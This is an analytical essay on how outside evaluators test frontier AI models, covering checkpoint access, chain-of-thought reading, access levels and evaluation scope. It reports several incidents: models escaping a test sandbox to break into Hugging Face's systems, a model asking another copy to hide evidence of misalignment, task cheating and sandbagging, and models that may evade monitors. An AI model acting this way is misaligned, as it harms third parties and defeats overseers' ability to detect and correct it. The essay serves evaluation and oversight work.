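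Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep access to a model after newer versions replace it, so that other researchers can repeat the tests and developers can't publish only the best runs. Continued access would also let an evaluator run a new test on both the old and new versions, which is the only way to tell whether a newly discovered problem was already in the old one.

### Apollo's case against testing only the final checkpoint

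The discussion so far assumes that tests aim to learn about the model the public will get. In September 2026 Apollo Research argued that this aim is too narrow, because some of the worst risks may arise before release. Companies use new models internally, often for a long time before selling them. A misaligned model could run unauthorized copies of itself inside the company or tamper with its successor's training. A test in the last week before release would come too late to prevent either.

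Apollo's July 2026 essay gives a separate reason, which applies even if nobody uses the early checkpoints. A scheming model can escape detection in its final form if it is careful enough to misbehave only when its developers can't see, and if its reasoning is too obscure for anyone to predict what it would do in other circumstances. A model might develop the tendency to scheme halfway through training, when its reasoning is still easy to read, and meet both conditions only by the end. For example, one checkpoint might write that it will give the graders what they want so that they leave its goals alone, and a later one might behave the same way without writing down why.

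There is evidence that such traits change during training. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research reports that its joint work with OpenAI showed that, as reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues, models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what users ask for. But this trait grew, and if that pattern is typical, the last checkpoint is the best place to look for it. Apollo's argument depends on a trait appearing and then becoming hidden, which nobody has yet documented in a scheming model. Apollo acknowledges that it is very uncertain and that nobody has seen a schemer emerge outside deliberate experiments. It thinks the possibility is plausible enough to justify testing for it now, partly because evaluators need practice. Apollo also intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in their becoming standard.

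Its main example of a danger before release is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes much of the activity to a highly capable research model that it used only internally. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

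Apollo concludes that testing final checkpoints could not have caught this behavior. That is clearly right about the research model, because an evaluator who started with a release candidate would never have received it. It is less clearly right about GPT-5.6 Sol, because METR had reported that model's unusually high rate of cheating a month earlier. OpenAI describes the break-in as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve their test, so METR had already seen a milder form of the same behavior, though it had no evidence that models would go as far as attacking another company.

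Access to the research model might not have been enough either. The models had begun communicating with one another, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure their full abilities. An evaluator who ran a single copy in a sealed environment could have missed behaviour that depended on many copies working together. Apollo similarly says that many risks depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model.

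OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to investigate what had happened. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, report that 95% of the agents ran on the unreleased model and that the investigators did not get access to it. OpenAI has since deactivated and quarantined the model. The investigators could read records of what the agents had done, but they couldn't run the model again under slightly different conditions to find out what had triggered its behaviour.

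### What it would cost to test many checkpoints

There are few outside evaluators, and testing ten checkpoints takes roughly ten times as much work as testing one. With METR's usual measurement, ten checkpoints would require about 10,000 runs, and people would have to read the suspicious ones. Much of the effort would go into models that no customer will use. Some of these models would have faults that the developer was about to fix, and publishing findings about them could alarm people about models that were never released.

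Apollo replies that these tests can run alongside training, so they needn't delay the release. This addresses the developer's schedule but not the shortage of evaluators. Apollo also describes a less demanding form, in which the evaluator sends the developer a fixed set of tests to run on its own checkpoints and gets back the full record of the model's answers. The evaluator then can't follow up on anything odd, and has to trust that the developer ran the tests on the checkpoints it named. Apollo considers it more useful for evaluators to query the checkpoints directly, but says developers could start with the less demanding form right away.

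Testing only a few well-chosen checkpoints would reduce the burden further. UK AISI suggests testing when a model passes the previous state of the art on general benchmarks, even if that happens during training. Another natural time to test is just before a company's own staff start using a model for real work. In its November 2026 pilots, OpenAI likewise offered Apollo "selected" checkpoints and METR a sample from one large training run, according to company statements quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

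The complaint about testing models nobody will use is strongest for checkpoints that a developer soon discards. Those results matter only for what they show about the finished model, and there is little evidence so far that they show much that tests of the finished model would miss. The complaint does not hold for models that a company uses internally. The research model in the Hugging Face incident had no customers, but it still broke into another company's systems.

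## What evaluators may do with the model and know about it

How much an evaluator can learn from a failed test depends on what it is allowed to do with the model and know about it. If an evaluator tells a model to take control of a server in a simulated company network and the model fails, the model may be unable to do the task. It may also be refusing, because the developer trained it to avoid such requests or built a filter that stops them. Or it may be sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose so that testers underestimate it. The score is the same in each case, but only inability is reassuring, because a user may find a way around a refusal and a sandbagging model may stop holding back after release.

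### Getting past refusals

An explicit refusal is easy to recognise, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company also trained GPT-5 to answer some risky questions safely and in general terms. An evaluator who gets a vague answer about a virus can't tell whether the model lacks the details or is leaving them out.

Refusals can come from the model's training or from systems around it. GPT-5 had two automated monitors for biology. A fast one picked out biological content, and a slower reasoning model decided whether the user could see the answer. Switching off such monitors lets the evaluator see everything the model writes. If the model itself still refuses, the evaluator also needs a helpful-only version.

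Some made-up arithmetic with real figures illustrates how much refusals can hide. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success on the easiest group of challenges against real software and hardware rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra. Suppose that those are the success rates when the models try, and that the models refuse as often as they did in OpenAI's tests:

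- GPT-5.6 Sol: 14% × 41% = 5.7%
- GPT-6 Astra: 63% × 8.5% = 5.4%

An evaluator who couldn't remove the refusals would judge the two models about equal, although one succeeds more than four times as often as the other when refusals are excluded.

Testing propensities on a helpful-only model can give misleading results, because removing the refusals may change other behaviour too. Apollo Research ran 26 evaluations on GPT-5, with more than 4,600 samples, designed to elicit deception. The ordinary model acted deceptively about 4% of the time and the helpful-only version 28%.

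### Reading the chain of thought

The raw chain of thought can help evaluators distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that is deliberately underperforming. In the network example, an evaluator with only the final answers would see both models fail. In the chain of thought, a model that can't do the task might write out a series of failed ideas, while a sandbagging model might write that a high score would be unwise.

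Reasoning text can also show why a model misbehaves. In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-5 was under pressure to falsify a log. It falsified the log 3.4% of the time when its instructions gave it the goal of keeping an aircraft in service, and 20.7% of the time when they described a goal as its only measure of success. In the second case, its reasoning often cited that wording as justification.

A model's chain of thought is less trustworthy if the developer has rewarded or penalised it during training, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have done this by accident. OpenAI investigated the effects on its models, and Redwood Research judged in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the disclosure would otherwise have raised. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, Redwood warned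 that misleading reasoning could make deliberate misbehaviour look like a mistake. An evaluator who reads the chain of thought therefore needs to know how the developer trained it.

### Tokens, rate limits and tools

A model can also fail because it runs out of tokens. In its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget up to then, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. A shortage of tokens is therefore unlikely to explain the remaining failures.

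Rate limits cap how many requests an evaluator can send in a given time, which limits how rare a behaviour the evaluator can rule out. Apollo's access to GPT-5's reasoning was rate-limited.

Tools and scaffolds can matter even more, since a model that can't run programs will fail the network task however much it knows about hacking. The developer's scaffold isn't always the best one. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes in METR's scaffold, but less than an hour in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. METR couldn't run both scaffolds on exactly the same tasks, and suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for different kinds of work. An evaluator free to try several scaffolds is less likely to underestimate a model because one scaffold suits it poorly.

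### Output probabilities, fine-tuning and activations

At each step, a model gives every possible next token a probability. Developers can let evaluators see these figures, usually as logarithms called log-probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given the tokens before it:

P(answer) = P(*t*₁) × P(*t*₂ | *t*₁) × P(*t*₃ | *t*₁, *t*₂) × …

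If a dangerous answer is three tokens long and their probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, the model will give that answer once in 1,000 tries on average. An evaluator with log-probabilities can calculate this from a single pass through the model. An evaluator who can only collect answers would have a 63% chance of seeing the answer at least once in 1,000 runs. The method works best for short answers that the evaluator can write down in advance. It is less suited to tasks like breaking into a network, which can be done in too many ways to list.

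Fine-tuning means training the model further on the evaluator's own examples. It can remove refusals and may expose sandbagging. If a model's score on the network task jumps after training on a handful of solutions, it probably had most of the skill already, since so few examples can't teach much. With thousands of examples, the evaluator can no longer easily separate hidden skill from newly learned skill. Charnock and colleagues consider fine-tuning especially valuable for models that customers can train further, because a malicious customer could do the same.

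Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. An evaluator who can read them can train a probe, a simple program that learns which internal patterns accompany a behaviour such as lying. A probe might detect sandbagging even when the model's chain of thought shows no sign of it. Charnock and colleagues cite research on open models in which methods like these uncovered harmful behaviour that questioning had missed. But they reported that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted full internal access on a closed model. A probe also has to learn from known examples. If researchers produced those examples by instructing a model to fail, the probe may not detect a model that deliberately fails without being told to.

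### What the developer tells the evaluator

Only the developer can explain some of a model's test failures. If the developer removed virology papers from the training data, a poor virology score is more likely to reflect a real lack of knowledge. If the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) forbids a subject, the model may do poorly on it because it is following those instructions. The developer's internal test results may contradict the evaluator's, and records of incidents inside the company can reveal behaviour that no short test would produce.

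METR received a checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 7 November 2025 and learned four days later that it was the final one. The next day, METR learned that the checkpoint might have had a bug that affected the results, and that it should ideally rerun its tests. Without that notice, METR could have mistaken the effects of a bug for a lack of ability in the model.

### The access levels of Charnock and colleagues

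Charnock and colleagues group these affordances into three access levels. They call model access "black-box" if the evaluator can only send requests and read the responses, "grey-box" if it has limited access to the internals or can fine-tune the model, and "white-box" if it has full access to the internals. Each level also includes a certain amount of information and a minimum testing time.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Suggested use |
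|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: requests to the model and its checkpoints, a helpful-only version, raw chain of thought, filters switched off | Subjects included in and left out of training, system prompt, tools, brief statements about internal results, how well the safeguards work | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, the filters' responses | AL1 plus deployment settings and detailed descriptions of internal tests | Large jumps in capability |
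| AL3 | AL2 plus activations, gradients (which show how changing each weight would change the output), fine-tuning with a custom objective, full access to the filters | AL2 plus a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, rules on staff access | Step changes in capability, when release depends on the result |

Some evaluators have had less access than AL1. METR, for instance, could read GPT-5's reasoning in only some of its assessments. The paper argues that developers could offer AL2 today, and describes AL3 as experimental. It relied on public information about current practice, so private agreements may give evaluators more access than it assumes.

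A developer can give evaluators deep access to the model but little information about it, or the reverse, but neither fully replaces the other. For example, a model might have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers. Even an evaluator with the whole training dataset would find it very hard to detect without looking inside the model. An evaluator with white-box access but only three days might not have time to use that access.

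### METR's evaluation of GPT-5

METR spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. It tentatively concluded that the model was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster, strategically mislead them about its abilities, sabotage AI development, or survive and copy itself outside human control. It thought this would probably remain true after some further development. It estimated the model's time horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 65 minutes to 4.5 hours.

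GPT-5 failed at least seven tasks on every attempt, and after classifying the failures, METR was confident that they reflected real limits in the model's abilities. METR also used a monitor based on o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, to check the reasoning from 789 runs for sandbagging, and found no clear sign of it. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that automated review of the reasoning caught many cases of cheating, which suggests that the model wasn't hiding everything a tester might object to.

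Finding no sandbagging in 789 runs puts its rate below about 0.4%, by the rule of three. This also assumes, optimistically, that the model writes down its intention to fail and that the monitor always notices. A later METR monitor, based on GPT-5, caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. METR used it on 51 runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, too few to rule out a rate of about 7% even if the monitor flagged none of them.

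METR asked OpenAI for information to support the assumptions behind its conclusions. In response to METR's "assurance checklist", OpenAI stated that:

- it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities;
- it had put no direct training pressure on GPT-5 to hide misaligned reasoning;
- it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results;
- it knew of no technique or internal tool that would drastically improve the model's performance.

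These statements help in judging whether METR could trust the reasoning text and whether it had brought out the model's full ability. METR said the background information gave it much higher confidence than in earlier pre-deployment evaluations. For the similar list it received on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR said it had assumed the statements were true without verifying them. OpenAI's accidental training on the chains of thought of other models is a reason for caution, since a developer can give such an assurance honestly and be wrong. The word "drastically" also does not rule out techniques that improve performance moderately.

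METR removed some material from its GPT-5 report before publication. Lucas Sato of METR said this included further details about the checklist, longer excerpts of the model's reasoning and context about an interim report METR had shared with OpenAI. Sato said the removals did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, and that this kind of pre-publication review was reasonable for a report not intended as formal oversight.

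OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that the teams were checking only for confidential material, and says it changed none of its conclusions. But it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. Sharing more information with an evaluator can therefore make it more confident in its findings, but can also let the developer block more of them.

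### Evaluation awareness

When METR staff read GPT-5's reasoning themselves, they found that the model sometimes considered whether it was being tested and changed its approach to suit the type of test. It correctly named the METR task it was working on in one run, but guessed the wrong test or organisation in others.

Apollo also found that GPT-5 often reasoned about what a grader would want. The model showed awareness less often in the runs where it acted covertly. Here is what that can imply, with invented figures for awareness. Suppose a model acts covertly in 4% of all runs and mentions the test in 30% of all runs, but in only 20% of the covert ones. Its rate of covert action is then

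- when it mentions the test: 0.20 × 4% / 0.30 ≈ 2.7%
- when it does not: 0.80 × 4% / 0.70 ≈ 4.6%

The overall figure of 4% would understate how often the model misbehaves when it doesn't mention a test. Apollo points out that the link between mentioning a test and misbehaving less is only a correlation. The scenarios that look most like tests may also offer the least incentive to misbehave.

Evaluators can make such comparisons only while models write their suspicions down. OpenAI calls a model's reasoning about oversight or feedback outside its scenario "metagaming", and warns that this reasoning may not stay visible in the chain of thought as training continues. If it disappears from the text, evaluators might still find it in the model's activations, but they would need a probe that reliably detects awareness in the model under test.

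### Why better access did not settle GPT-5.6 Sol's score

For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up the Codex scaffold, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. Even so, METR's estimate of the model's time horizon ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated.

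Most kinds of access and information help an evaluator understand why a model failed, but with GPT-5.6 Sol, METR couldn't tell how many of the successes were real. An evaluator can sometimes see from the reasoning text that a model copied the answer from hidden files, but not whether it would have solved the task honestly without them. METR would have needed tasks that the model couldn't cheat on, which OpenAI's access terms could not provide.

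Cheating had been a smaller problem seven months earlier. METR confirmed it in 14 of 385 runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and counting those runs as failures lowered the time horizon from about 3 hours 50 minutes to about 2 hours 40 minutes. METR's conclusion about risk would have been the same with either figure.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It had no robust measurement of its own, so it based this judgment partly on OpenAI's benchmark scores. METR had better access than before, but it also relied more on information from OpenAI.

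OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found this partly reassuring, because if OpenAI catches and reports such behaviour, its monitoring would probably also catch more worrying tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. But the model did little to hide its misbehaviour, so these cases are weak evidence that the monitoring would catch a more careful model. METR recognised this, and said it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. It added that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation can't check for this, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

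### UK AISI's test of the Astra models

Generous terms for evaluators can also make a model look more dangerous than the product the public will use. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional research company with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

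The models had several advantages. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the institute had disabled their cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the public versions. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, explains that the network had automated protection but no person or AI system responding to the attack. UK AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation. A setup error let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, a stage that might have stopped them.

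Some of the conditions limited the models' performance. UK AISI thought better scaffolds, larger budgets or a person guiding the model could improve the results.

If the 12 runs were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under these conditions was probably at least 78%, because a model with that rate would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time. To find the rate on a correctly configured network, UK AISI would have to fix the error and test again. Twelve more runs at the median price would cost about $2,000 in model use.

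The comparison between models is more reliable than the success rate. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantages and still failed, the error alone can't explain why the Astra models succeeded, though they may have been better at exploiting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is also stronger evidence of inability than it would have been with safeguards on. The Astra successes are good evidence of what the models can do without safeguards or active defenders, but weaker evidence of what a customer could do with them against a company that is monitoring its network.

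By contrast, neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any of Irregular's hardest challenges, which it calls "Elite". The two organisations used different targets, so their results don't conflict, but someone who read only one set could get a very different impression of the model.

### Why developers limit access

Developers have good reasons to withhold some access and information. According to Charnock and colleagues, an outsider who can see a model's log-probabilities may be able to work out its size and parts of its design, and one who can see its activations and gradients might recover some of its weights. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Leaked notes about weaknesses in a filter would help attackers. Evaluators who work with several developers could accidentally pass secrets from one to another. The developer's staff also have to set up the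 access, supervise it and answer questions.

These reasons apply much more to some affordances than to others. With a larger token budget, the developer spends more money but reveals almost nothing about how it built the model. A helpful-only model is useful to criminals even if they learn nothing about its design.

Charnock and colleagues propose several safeguards. Evaluators could analyse the model through a controlled interface while its weights stay on the developer's servers, or they could work at the developer's offices. The developer could issue accounts that expire automatically, give each evaluator only the information needed for its work, and log everything the evaluator opens. Assigning a staff member to each evaluation could reduce the time other staff spend on it.

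Developers have already allowed some of this. They have let outsiders fine-tune models and see log-probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government institutes several versions of their safeguards, along with details of the design and known weaknesses. It is less clear that developers would trust a nonprofit with 20 staff as much as a government institute.

The proposals for AL3 are mostly untried on closed frontier models. Secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer where an evaluator could run an analysis without seeing the developer's secrets, still require everyone involved to be online at the same time. Zero-knowledge proofs would let a developer prove a statement about a model without revealing the data behind it, but they probably need to be more efficient before anyone can rely on them at this scale.

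Charnock and colleagues also point out that banks and drug companies routinely admit outside inspectors. The comparison supports escorts, document rooms and background checks, but it is weaker for model weights, because someone who copies them has the model itself and doesn't need to build a factory, as someone who copied a drug company's files would. On-site work would reduce that risk if the evaluators' computers couldn't be used to take data out of the building, but staff would have the extra work of hosting and supervising the visitors. OpenAI's embedded assessments, which began as pilots in November 2026, are an early trial of on-site work.

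## Which risks and which parts of development are in scope

An evaluator learns only about the subjects it studies, even with full access to a model and months to use it. The scope of an evaluation has four dimensions: the risk domain, the question, the models and the stage of development.

The risk domain is the kind of harm an evaluation covers. Common domains are biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy (a model acting for long periods without human control), deception, and harm to users.

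For a given harm, an evaluator may examine the model's ability to cause it, the model's tendencies or the strength of its safeguards. The evaluator may also examine company practice, such as whether the developer's staff would notice and respond if a model attacked a network. Assessing company practice requires evidence that evaluators can't get by querying a model. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 assessment of the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic supplied the unredacted assessment, an internal team's draft review of it, written answers and interviews with key employees.

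An agreement also specifies which models the evaluator may test. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. It added an appendix on two sibling models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September, and another a week later on always-on agents called "dots". An evaluator whose agreement covered only pre-release testing of Astra would not have tested Sol, Luna or the dots, even though the dots run on Astra.

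An evaluation can cover a model's training, internal use or release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessments to models the company has deployed externally. It covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documents should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration it was still working towards.

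Five domains, four questions and three stages make 60 combinations for each model. Some hardly apply and some matter far more than others, but even a large evaluation usually covers only a few of the 60.

### A thorough test with a narrow scope

SecureBio had access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra for three weeks before its release on 17 November 2026. SecureBio tested versions of the same checkpoint with different safeguards, including one with no biological safeguards, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It used five sets of difficult biology questions, two long tasks in which the model worked as an agent, a refusal test and manual questioning by virologists. OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full ability, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

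On a virology test where experts score 21.6%, the model scored about 61%, roughly three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra, but it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two of the other question sets. SecureBio concluded that the changes were mixed, with no distinct jump in biological ability.

SecureBio's testing was careful, but it didn't directly measure hacking ability. UK AISI found that the same model, with its cyber safeguards off, broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every run. SecureBio's scores would have been the same if the model had failed every time. Abilities in different fields tend to rise together, so a biology score roughly indicates other skills, but nobody could have predicted the network result from it.

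A narrow scope can mislead in the same way within one domain. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of its simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 100% of its tests of finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85%. On evading detection, the two models scored 52% and 51%, so an evaluator that had agreed to study only evasion would have reported almost no change.

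### Which domains outsiders test

For GPT-5, OpenAI had outsiders test autonomy, scheming, laboratory planning and hacking. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra and the evaluators' own reports show a similar selection a year later:

| Subject | Outside testers named |
|---|---|
| Biology | SecureBio |
| Cyberattack | Irregular, UK AISI |
| Alignment (whether the model acts as its developers intend) | Apollo Research, UK AISI |
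| Whether monitors can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning | UK AISI |
| Malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads | Gray Swan |
| Health and mental health | None |
| Hallucinations (false statements the model presents as fact) | None |
| Protections for users under 18 | None |
| Harmful requests that combine text and images | None |

Outsiders mostly tested for potentially catastrophic risks, while OpenAI alone tested for most of the everyday harms. OpenAI gets outside advice on some of these harms, but that doesn't give the public a second set of test results. A network of physicians and a council on well-being help guide its work on mental health.

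Most of the published evidence came from OpenAI, even where outsiders took part. According to the card's table of contents, the alignment chapter runs to about 23 pages, and the outside evaluations take up two or three of them. The monitoring chapter is longer, and UK AISI's part is about one page. Page counts are a crude measure, since evaluators can publish more elsewhere, but they show how much of the card relies on OpenAI's own tests.

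OpenAI also made an error on one of the developer-only subjects. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, its test of answers about health, because it had misconfigured the original evaluation. The wrong scores had been public for 19 days. Outside evaluators make mistakes too, as UK AISI did when it set up its simulated network. But two teams working separately are unlikely to make the same mistake, so if an outside team had also run the test, a large disagreement between the results would have prompted someone to look for an error.

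Anthropic's named evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, cover mostly the same risks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds a review of Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research, so Anthropic has let an outside group examine its written arguments about risk as well as its models.

A list of testers doesn't always show what each one did. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) asked companies to name their outside testers and the risks they had covered. OpenAI listed the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and described their work as additional validation "for key risks", a phrase that doesn't specify which tester covered which risk.

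The available comparison with Google DeepMind concerns how fully developers describe their tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) scored reports against STREAM, a list of details that developers should disclose about tests for chemical and biological risk. OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19. These reports date from 2025, so the order may have changed. A low score means that outsiders have less information to judge the test, not that the test was bad.

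### What OpenAI asked for in September 2026

On 22 September 2026 OpenAI published its priorities and principles for outside assessment. The document, by Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside safety experts, covers assessments that can run for longer than a pre-release test and needn't coincide with a release. It names four areas, as OpenAI set them out:

- **Safety cases.** Assessors check whether the evidence supports the company's arguments and whether staff kept to the stated conditions. They also examine whether training rewards deception, sabotage or getting around restrictions.
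- **Safeguards.** With grey-box access, assessors test protections against jailbreaks and misaligned behaviour under realistic conditions.
- **The company's own tests.** Assessors audit OpenAI's evaluations of chemical, biological and cyber risk, AI self-improvement and misalignment.
- **Serious incidents.** Outsiders investigate cases such as the Hugging Face break-in, which calls for skills in computer forensics and in analysing a model's reasoning.

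This scope is much wider than that of a typical pre-release test because it includes company practice, training and internal use. None of the four areas explicitly includes everyday harm to users, although a safety case for a public product could cover it.

The seven principles describe how the work should run:

1. The developer and the assessor agree on the scope in advance and record the safety claims under assessment.
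2. The developer gives access in proportion to the task, within limits that protect its intellectual property.
3. Assessors make their methods transparent.
4. Assessors demonstrate their expertise and independence.
5. Assessors protect confidential information.
6. Assessors give practical advice on fixing the weaknesses they find.
7. Both sides follow responsible practices for publication.

As Constantin explains OpenAI's definition, a safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that can be tested with evidence. It should state the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. "The model is safe" would be too vague. An invented example that would qualify is "Our monitor catches at least 95% of attempts to disable logging during internal coding work", since an assessor could stage a few hundred attempts and count how many the monitor caught.

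Recording such claims in advance prevents a developer from weakening a claim after a bad result and an assessor from searching through many measures and reporting only the worst one. But an assessor who checks only the developer's claims won't look at risks the claims don't cover. If OpenAI had made claims about monitoring in its own network but none about models reaching other companies' systems, an assessor could have confirmed every claim and still missed the danger that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI does say that access should help assessors "identify risks we may have missed". That would require time and access for work outside the recorded claims.

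OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, and developers may request redactions. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra is a good argument for allowing time for fixes. With automated filters off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of requests in one test of dangerous biology tasks, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated configurations a week later. The updated variant refused every request in the test. SecureBio published both the fault and the fix on 2 December, when the fault was less useful to anyone who wanted to exploit it.

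That fault was unusually easy to correct. A tendency to deceive might take months to train away, or the developer might not know how. If publication had to wait for a fix, customers could use the model in the meantime without knowing about the problem. A fixed publication deadline would avoid this, and the assessor could still withhold details that would help an attacker.

*OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was in talks with METR, Redwood Research and others but had named no partner and set no terms of access. By November, OpenAI had signed agreements that split the choice of what to study between itself and the evaluators. It chose its largest reinforcement learning run for METR, which would "independently set assessment priorities" within that run, according to the company's statement quoted by Mowshowitz. Apollo Research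 was to assess four claims about whether models might subvert oversight, but the scope of that work was in dispute by December.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR had already tried an arrangement in which the evaluator had more say over the scope. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, it assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using inside their own companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covers these companies as a whole instead of individual models. METR designed the process to be repeatable periodically, whether or not anyone was about to release a model.

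Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. The companies also supplied private information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

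METR asked whether a group of agents could start running without human knowledge or permission, which it calls a "rogue deployment". It organised the evidence by means (the agents' abilities), motive (their tendencies) and opportunity (safeguards and company practice). The assessment therefore covered all four of the questions that scope can include, but only for one family of risks at one stage. It did not cover misuse by customers or harm to users.

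METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop them. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. This gave METR more freedom than it had a month later with GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve its report.

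But any company could leave without public notice until it approved the release of its private information. The four that METR names all stayed, but readers can't tell whether another company took part and then left. The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public facts about themselves. METR explicitly noted redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that this was a subjective judgment.

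METR also acknowledges that its dependence on good relations with the companies influenced both the silent exit option and its relatively high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so readers learn about the industry's monitoring but have little basis for judging which company's is weakest. METR stands by its conclusions but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

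In its progress report the following month, METR wrote that the breadth of the analysis and the depth of access had let it bound the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. That is fair as far as the technical evidence goes, because METR could combine its tests with private accounts of incidents and information about the models' architecture, which it couldn't have got from testing a single release. But there were still limits on what the companies had to disclose, and they were still free to leave.

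Because METR controlled its methods, it could also decide which evidence to trust. It gave little weight to standard tests of propensity and more to what agents had done in real work and difficult tasks. If a developer had specified a set of propensity tests, the report would have been based on evidence METR considers weak. Even so, METR could not obtain equally deep evidence at every company. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the monitoring of AI agents, in a separate project that an Anthropic staff member had initiated. The report's main account of the evidence describes no equivalent exercise at the other three companies.

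### Who should choose the scope

A developer can direct outside testing better because it sees internal scores months before anyone else and can tell which abilities have improved sharply. Before release, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level for cyber risk, so it made sense to have outsiders concentrate on hacking. Dividing up the work also matters because at most a few hundred people do it full-time. If a developer assigns biology to SecureBio and cyberattack to Irregular, they don't both spend their three weeks on the same thing.

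OpenAI invited outside scrutiny of the risks it rated most severe in Astra, but the card names no outside tester for whether the model gives teenagers bad advice or invents medical facts. This pattern suggests that developers may steer outsiders away from subjects that would embarrass them. A finding that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises how capable it is, while findings about bad advice or invented medical facts have no such benefit and could help someone suing the company. The more innocent explanation is that the best-known evaluators specialise in catastrophic risks.

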